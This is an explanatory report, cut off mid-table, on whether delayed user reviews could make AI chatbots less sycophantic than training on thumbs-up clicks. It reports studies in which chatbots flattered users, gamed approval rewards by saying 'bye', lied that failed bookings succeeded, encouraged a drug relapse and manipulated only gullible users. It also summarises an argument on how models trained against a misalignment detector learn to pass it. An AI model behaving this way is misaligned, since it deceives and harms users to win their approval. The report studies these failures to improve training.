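# Can aggregated user reviews train AI better than momentary approval?

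## How does a review differ from a thumbs-up?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in large amounts of writing. This alone doesn't make them good advisers, so developers train them further on people's judgments of their answers. Some judgments come from paid raters, and others from ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. A click records momentary approval, which is a user's reaction during or just after an exchange, before anyone knows its consequences.

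People tend to like hearing that they are right, so a chatbot trained on their instant reactions may learn to flatter them instead of advising them well. Researchers call this sycophancy. One possible remedy is to collect reviews from many users after they have had time to see how the AI's help turned out. The developer would then combine these reviews into one estimate, such as an average. Customers have reviewed shops, hotels and restaurants in a similar way for decades.

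Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her £20,000 in savings into her plan to open a bakery. The chatbot calls the plan well thought out and encourages her to go ahead, and she clicks thumbs-up. Six months later, with the bakery open and its accounts in front of her, she writes a review of the chatbot. The click and the review are both her feedback on the same AI, but they reach the developer by different routes and contain different information.

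### From a click to a change in behaviour

Developers usually use feedback to shape an AI's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with collecting people's judgments as ratings or comparisons. A rating scores one answer by itself, with a thumb or with one to five stars. A comparison asks a person which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because a comparison is a relative judgment, the winning answer may still be a bad one.

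Imagine that the chatbot drafts two replies to the bakery question. Reply A praises the plan and tells her to go ahead. Reply B points out that the plan assumes full sales from the first week and suggests holding back half of her savings. A rater reads both and picks one.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, its prediction of how well people will judge that answer. To get from "this rater picked A" to a number, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

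P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives reply A, the encouraging one, a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose reply A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course.

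Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the formula gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the rater picks A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when she picks B. Training reduces the total penalty over all the comparisons as far as it can.

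A thumbs-up rates a single reply, with no rival answer to compare, so it needs slightly different treatment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on a similar reaction, a heart emoji that users could attach to a reply. The researchers labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one, given the conversation. They used that probability as the reward. The zeros include replies that users disliked as well as replies that nobody bothered to react to. Under this scheme, the bakery user's thumbs-up would be recorded as a 1 alongside her question and the reply, with no information about the bakery itself, which did not yet exist.

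The last stage changes the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A developer usually combines several signals with different weights, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

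Developers also put a brake on the process so that the model does not drift into odd text that happens to score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard form of the goal, which in words is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

Here the divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of reply A against reply B by exp(β × (r(A) − r(B))). If the starting model produced the two replies equally often and the score gap is 1, reply A's share rises to 73% when β is 1, which matches the share of raters who would choose it, and to 95% when β is 3. A moderate preference among raters could therefore become almost a fixed habit in the chatbot. Halpern and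 colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can also grow at this stage.

In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot drafts several answers to the same question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The chatbot's parameters don't change.

### Training a model and choosing between models

Developers can also use feedback after training. A developer with two finished versions of a chatbot can show each to some of its users, count the thumbs and release the version that did better. Feedback is a selection signal when it is used to choose between finished models or versions without adjusting their parameters, and a training signal when it is used to adjust parameters. The same clicks can serve as both. Han and colleagues built their reward model for either use, and OpenAI used thumbs both ways for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew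 in April 2025 for being too sycophantic.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that selection is more than a gentler form of training, even though both favour whatever scores well. In its analogy, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French, and each tests people by having them translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by and asks, and the first person who can do it probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob's test is nearly useless because, unlike Alice's, it gave people a chance to prepare.

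In the post's example, a developer wants an AI with good aims (an "aligned" AI), and one training idea in ten produces one. A test passes 90% of the good models and fails 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 finished models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so a developer who discards failures until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting a good one. If the developer uses the test in training instead, and the test is easy to get round, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training mostly teaches bad models to pass.

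Real developers fall somewhere between Alice and Bob, because they look at how earlier versions scored when deciding what to try next. According to the post, a selection test can become less informative this way, though more slowly. The result also depends heavily on how informative the test was to begin with. In the post's pessimistic variant, where one model in a hundred is good and good models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. And if flattering versions of a chatbot get more thumbs-ups than candid ones, choosing by thumbs-ups selects for flattery, even if the developer keeps them out of training. So a proposal to "use reviews" has to specify whether they would be used to train models or to choose between them.

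### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, defined it more loosely as seeking human approval "in unwanted ways", without specifying which ways are unwanted. This report uses the sense in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which ties the term to the validity of what the user has said.

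*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A chatbot that agrees is being sycophantic. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been correct. Training on an evaluation that penalised such correct agreement could produce a chatbot that contradicts people for the sake of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a fault, which they call inappropriate pushback.

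*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count politeness, warmth or fitting empathy as sycophancy as long as they do not displace the model's independent judgment. Under its definition, a chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false, if it leaves out a correction the user needed.

Whether reply A was sycophantic therefore depends on the bakery plan. If the rent is affordable and the sales forecast is cautious, encouragement was the right answer. If the plan assumes full sales from the first week, the chatbot should have said so, even if gently. Her wish to run a bakery is a preference, which the chatbot should not try to correct. What happened afterwards is evidence about the plan, but it doesn't settle whether the reply was sycophantic, because luck also affects whether a bakery succeeds.

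*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you "short-term happy", regardless of the long-term consequences. If that is the problem, asking people for their opinion later is a natural thing to try.

### What "review" bundles together

The everyday contrast between a review and a thumbs-up conflates at least four differences: when the person judges, how much her judgment covers, whether she gives reasons, and whether she is writing for other people.

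US consumer law shows that the features of a review don't always occur together. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business that appears on a site or platform for displaying such evaluations. A bare star rating counts, and the definition has no waiting period, so five stars left a minute after installing an app are legally a review. FTC staff guidance on the rule does, however, treat paid-for reviews that arrive implausibly soon after purchase as a warning sign of fakery. A thumbs-up sent privately to the developer is not a review, because nobody publishes it. The legal definition therefore requires a certain object and an audience but neither delay nor reasons, whereas an after-the-fact review, as defined above, requires the delay.

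The main reason to hope that reviews will train AI better is that they come later. The bakery user clicks thumbs-up before she has spent any money, and writes her review after six months of takings. But the delay only helps if she learns something relevant in the meantime. If she had never opened the bakery, she would know little more in month six than on day one. Her standards may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the ways human preferences don't behave like a fixed quantity.

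A review also differs from a thumbs-up in scope, which is distinct from timing. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise classifies how fine-grained feedback is separately from when people give it. A thumbs-up rates one reply, while a review covers months of use, during which the chatbot may have drafted letters, scaled up recipes and changed version twice. The reward model described above needs a score for a particular answer to a particular question, which a verdict on the whole product does not supply. At first sight, such a verdict seems more useful for choosing between versions.

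A written review can convey more about a user's reasons than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a single bit. It can explain, for example, that the chatbot never asked about rent, so the developer knows what to fix. But many reviews are only star ratings, and a developer could also collect reasons by putting a comment box beside the thumb. Lambert mentions written critiques as a richer alternative to bare labels, though they are harder to collect and not much used in practice.

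Only the developer sees a thumbs-up, whereas people write reviews for strangers who are deciding whether to trust the same chatbot. Reviewers can also see what others have already written.

A review, like a thumbs-up, comes from the person who asked for the advice, and she has her own plan and pride at stake. Lambert relays researcher John Schulman's question about whether someone other than the prompt's author should do the labelling, to avoid sycophancy.

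Developers pool thumbs as well as reviews, so pooling does not distinguish the two, though people often associate reviews first with "the wisdom of many users". A reward model, as Halpern and colleagues explain, compresses many people's judgments into one score per answer. If 70 raters in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and the scores preserve nothing else about the hundred opinions. The raters need not have seen the same conversation, because the reward model generalises from the bakery question to other people's cafés and food trucks. So if reviews do turn out to give a less sycophantic signal than thumbs, the reason cannot be that they combine many people's views.

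Timing and scope are the two features that matter most for how a developer could use the feedback, and they can vary independently:

| | One exchange | The whole product |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate judgment** | She clicks thumbs-up under the reply about her savings. | She gives the chatbot app five stars on her first evening with it. |
| **Delayed judgment** | Six months on, the app shows her the old reply and she scores it, knowing how the bakery has done. | Six months on, she reviews the chatbot after using it every week. |

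The lower-left cell is a hindsight rating, a score a person gives one exchange after seeing or experiencing its outcome. Researchers have already trained models on a version of it. The thumbs-up and the six-month review are in opposite corners, so a developer who replaced one with the other would change both the timing and the scope, and usually the reasons and the audience too. If the model improved, the developer couldn't tell which change was responsible.

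## How far does momentary approval make an AI sycophantic?

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Users had complained publicly that the new version flattered them. OpenAI agreed, and said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

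The episode seems to show that momentary approval makes an AI sycophantic, and later experiments partly support that conclusion. But they also suggest that some models acquire most of their sycophancy before training uses anyone's approval, which complicates the case for replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with something better.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI mostly attributes the sycophancy to a change in the balance of reward signals. In its view, the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and the update weakened that signal's influence. OpenAI gave no weights, but the two replies to the woman who wants to open a bakery show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid reply one point above the encouraging one, while the thumbs signal scores the encouraging reply two points above the candid one. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward,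 the candid reply scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower, and training starts to favour encouragement even if the developer never decided that flattery is good.

The flattery may also have come from other changes in the update, which altered how the model used its memory of users and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's "early assessment" was that the changes made the model more sycophantic when combined, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours more agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Its post reports no test of the update without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery they caused.

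Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' apparent enthusiasm more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. The A/B test relied on the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded, so it was unlikely to expose the problem.

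The company's first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say how it would measure such satisfaction. A few days later, OpenAI made a different kind of promise: it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. The first promise is to collect better reactions from users. The second is to overrule users' reactions when other evidence points the other way, and a developer could keep it without collecting a single review. (Some users were fond enough of GPT-4o to protest when OpenAI later retired it.)

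### What Meta learned from hearts and thumbs

In a cleaner test at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then built three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to those predictions. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" one and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

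Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of replies, or 100 in every 100,000. The moderate version raised that by 9.7%, to about 110, and the aggressive version by 28%, to about 128. Helpfulness scores, which came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Safety scores also fell in both.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The chatbot also said goodbye more often. Users tended to leave hearts as a conversation closed, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline version to 2.0% and then 2.8%. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it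 said goodbye turn after turn. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend.

The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of answer quality. The reward model was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

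Han and colleagues found that a small weight on momentary approval can push a chatbot towards whatever pleases people at the moment of clicking and make it less helpful. They didn't measure sycophancy, so we don't know how often the resulting chatbot agreed with a user who was wrong. Cheerfulness alone doesn't count as sycophancy.

Meta chose hearts because they seemed to track something longer-lasting than momentary approval. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a new user hearted on her first day, the odds that she was still active between days 8 and 14 were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. But this is a correlation among users, and people who like the product may both click more and come back more. The A/B test results covered hearts but not whether the heart-trained versions kept more users. Coming back in the second week also doesn't mean the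 advice was good, since the bakery owner might return every day to a chatbot that keeps praising her plan. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals to try next, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a particular reply.

A second team at Meta was more wary of clicks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up, and found systematic quirks in when people click. Users often gave no thumbs-up while the chatbot was asking clarifying questions, then gave one when it provided a concrete answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. In the bakery case, "How much is the rent?" would get no thumbs-up, but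 a confident business plan would get one. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, and the team concluded that this reproduced the problem OpenAI had reported with ChatGPT. It judged these predictors unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores when choosing good sample answers for the model to learn from.

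Nie and colleagues also report a failure in the same paper. Before each release, the team used reward models to compare the new version's replies with the old version's. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had usually had a win rate between 50% and 65%. A reward model trained on internal testers' conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, people who used the characters chatted with them 2.9% less, and the measure of how regularly people used them rose by only 0.05%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

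Version 12 is weaker evidence against thumbs ratings than it may seem. The paper does not say that the team trained it on clicks, and the main reward in the project came from trained annotators who compared replies. The model failed because it learned to score well on a reward model in ways that didn't please people. That can happen with any signal, including one built from carefully written reviews. Falling engagement also isn't the harm people worry about with sycophancy, since a flattering chatbot might well keep people talking longer.

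### What can a model learn from users it can fool?

Neither Meta team looked at whether users came to harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated the worst case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small chatbot that its developer had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round they collected conversations, then trained the chatbot with the best-rated as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

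Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user was a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after a heroin overdose and was nervous about a visit from a food critic. The chatbot told him a small hit was a great idea. In another setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets and tables, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the error message and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

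In those first experiments every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by having only a small fraction of users reward it, and by giving the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to treat everyone else properly. In one pair of conversations, the same man said he had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and incompetent, and that his stress was their fault.

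Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed this, since the trained chatbots often scored no worse on them than the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared.

Williams and colleagues also tried having a second language model veto conversations it considered harmful, so that the chatbot never learned from them. Developers might otherwise give this job to human annotators. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of making them. For instance, it suggested to one film fan that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total. It also improved the benchmark scores, which made a harmful chatbot look safer.

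The users in these experiments were programs, and the researchers designed their reactions. Nobody knows how many real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. But the argument holds even if only a few would, provided that the chatbot can tell who they are.

The simulations also suggest that later feedback would help in some cases but not others. The couple discover a false booking when they arrive at the restaurant, so a rating collected the next morning would penalize the lie that had earned a thumbs-up. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to take some risky step, and those who took it enjoyed the experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. One, an organ-transplant patient, skipped a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection and reported feeling free and liberated. He gave his approval after acting on the advice but before any damage to the organ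 could show, so a rating collected a day later might still miss the harm.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The case against training AI on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings depends on people rewarding agreement even when they would be better off without it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on this. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

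A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), details two of those experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person who had described it online, and saw an AI reply that either backed or blamed them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality on average, rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions, and trusted it 6% to 9% more. After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

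People didn't seem to realise that they were rewarding flattery. Participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the other one. If they had known they were being flattered, a developer could perhaps have asked them to discount the flattery.

However, the live chat compared two extremes. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most good advisers do neither, so we can't infer from the 9% gap how people would rate a reply that tactfully explained where they went wrong. The disputes in the live chat were also ambiguous, so the agreeable reply may sometimes have been correct. The first experiment is stronger on this point because it used quarrels in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the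 wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) found, by contrast, that advice from a measurably sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average. The 1,500 participants made choices in 30 settings drawn from economics and the social sciences. The AI used flattering language and gave them more reasons for what they already leaned towards, but the information in its advice outweighed the flattery. A more sycophantic AI shifted people less, and participants did not prefer it.

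Both results may well be right. People discussing their own quarrels have more reason to want to be cleared of blame than people making a choice in an experiment. Participants may also dislike being condemned more than they enjoy being flattered, in which case Cheng and colleagues mostly measured that dislike. No study has made both comparisons with the same people.

We can also find out what people reward by looking at the judgments that developers already collect. In an early study from 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they studied, and found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many researchers have since repeated the explanation that models learn to flatter from human preferences, usually without testing it.

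In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reexamined three public collections of human judgments and checked whether each claim the user made was right. They graded the answers on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating her. They then calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, a collection released by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 10.6 points.

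| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is harmless. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the gap was 14.2 points on valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate. (A model might still learn from such cases that agreement pays in general.)

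The Chatbot Arena row is the worrying one. Its votes come from real users picking the answer they like better as they chat, so they are the closest of the three to a thumbs-up. These users leaned towards agreement most strongly when their moral claim was invalid, which is where agreement does most damage, and the lean roughly doubled as the stakes rose. The annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on invalid moral claims. People may judge more soberly when the question isn't their own, but the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and available answers, and any of these could explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the judgments and did not train a model on them, so they don't show how much sycophancy a gap of 23 points would produce.

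### Sycophancy before preference training

To see what training on preferences adds, researchers need copies of a model from before and after it, but commercial developers rarely release both. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training.

Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning), and finally trained on comparisons between answers (preference training). Yang and colleagues ran three tests after each stage. These measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows each sycophancy score, in per cent, just before and after preference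 training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Averaged over all nine, the change is about a quarter of a point. On the self-image test, the big jump came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning took OLMo 3 from 52.9% to 83.9%. The largest rise at any later stage was an 11.7-point increase in OLMo 3's tendency to side with opinions. It came in the final round of training, which rewards answers that a computer can check and doesn't use anyone's approval.

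Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data triggered a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers. The example answers and the preference data triggered it to a similar degree on average, but training included 7 to 43 times as many example answers. For all three models, the four datasets that triggered the pattern most were collections of example answers. The preference data also favored sycophancy, since the answers marked as better triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones did in all three model families.

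This is good evidence against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. It is much less informative about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The preference stages used fixed, published sets of paired answers, and Yang and colleagues describe no stage in which a model trained on clicks from live users. So the study doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a thumbs signal to a model that already has millions of users, which is what OpenAI did. The models are also small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may respond differently.

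Yang and colleagues acknowledge a second gap. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If users' or raters' approval made those models flattering, the small models could have picked up flattery by imitating them, and it would then show up as something learned before preference training. The team could not check this because the companies keep their training recipes private.

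### How much could a better user signal remove?

Nobody has compared sycophancy in two otherwise identical models, one trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other on later reviews. Existing results allow some rough reasoning.

If a better signal only avoided the harm that the old one added, it would change little in the models that Yang and colleagues studied. Undoing preference training's worst effect would bring Tülu 3 from 92.0% back down to 84.8% on the opinion test, which most people would still call sycophantic. The thumbs ratings may have added more in GPT-4o, since people noticed the difference within days. But the model was already flattering people five months before that update. For their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose four quarrels in which a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with a writer whom the online community thought was in the wrong.

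Some sycophancy also comes from sources that no user signal directly controls. Developers often have one AI grade another's answers during training, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the grader's instructions affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values that they thought likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two sets of instructions for each, one stressing the value and the other its opposite. For all 20 values, a small model agreed inappropriately more often when its grader was told to stress the value, by about 3 points on average. Personal information had an effect even without training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to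 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently build models that resist this effect.

A signal that consistently gave flattery lower scores could reduce even the sycophancy that thumbs ratings didn't cause, because training can remove habits a model picked up earlier. Preference training on ordinary preference data, for example, cut the rate at which SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave up correct answers by more than 5 percentage points each. With such a signal, it would matter much less that most of the problem began elsewhere. Thumbs ratings usually come too early to provide it, because users haven't yet seen how the advice turned out. Later reviews would do better only if people who had followed flattering advice and seen it go wrong then marked it down.

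## Do users judge better once they know the outcome?

In an online shopping experiment, people's average rating of a misleading chatbot fell by more than a point on a five-point scale once they learned what they had really bought. Their rating of a more honest chatbot hardly changed. So people can lower their rating of advice they liked at first, at least when somebody shows them plainly that it was wrong. In ordinary life they often don't find out, or they interpret what happened so that the advice still looks good.

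The experiment tested Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a training method that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* as an alternative to training on immediate ratings.

### The forecast inside an immediate rating

A user who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI has just influenced her guess. A chatbot trained on such ratings can therefore raise its score either by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic about bad advice.

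In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format. Only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three televisions on offer, and none of them has 8K. A dishonest chatbot tells her that two of them do, so she buys one, while an honest chatbot tells her that none do, so she leaves without buying.

Let b be the probability that she gives, after the conversation, to her television having 8K. Let p be the probability that it really does, estimated without regard to anything the chatbot told her. If a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, then

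foresight value of buying = b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

hindsight value of buying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A persuasive lie might bring b to 0.95, which gives it a foresight value of 0.9. The honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so a rating at the end of the chat favours the lie. But no television in the shop has 8K, so p is 0 and the lie's hindsight value is −1, one point below the honest answer.

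The chatbot can raise b by talking, but it can't raise p. The chatbot can still earn a reward for good advice by influencing what the customer buys, but it can't influence how well the purchase then performs.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for training data is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what would happen after the conversation. The argument can hold even if the simulation is inaccurate. If the model wrongly estimated a 30% chance that the television had 8K, the lie would still score 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 and lose. An estimate above 50% would reward the lie, but the chatbot couldn't cause that error by making bolder claims, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

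How much hindsight is enough? Suppose a user cares about each month's results γ times as much as the previous month's, and R is the gap between the best and worst possible month. After N months, the results she hasn't yet seen can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 at the start, 4.8 after six months and 0.7 after two years. On those assumptions, almost half of what matters to the bakery owner would still lie ahead when she wrote her six-month review, so it would involve a good deal of forecasting. The mathematics also assumes that she judges the results she has seen correctly, apart from random error, but psychologists have found several reasons to doubt this.

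### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. For each task they collected 10,000 training comparisons, in which a simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two rival stores, decided whether to buy, and then picked the store with the better service. In the ordinary version, the customer judged the service without seeing the outcome. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned whether its purchase met its requirement.

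The researchers scored the results by "true utility", which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In another television example, two sets had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the $1,010 set and said it had 8K, while the one trained on hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

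In the shopping task, training Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback with one common method raised simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. Hindsight training produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). When the researchers replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B itself, which predicts outcomes less accurately, true utility still reached 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulation is good enough, at least for simple purchases.

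The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. After training Llama-3-8B only on shopping, the team measured how far its answers shifted when the user's stated preferences changed, where a lower score is better. The original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0% and the hindsight version 66.7%. Hindsight training did better than immediate feedback, as hoped, but only by 3.3 points. Most of the sycophancy remained, so learning to be honest about products evidently doesn't teach a model to resist users' preferences in general.

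### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

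| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
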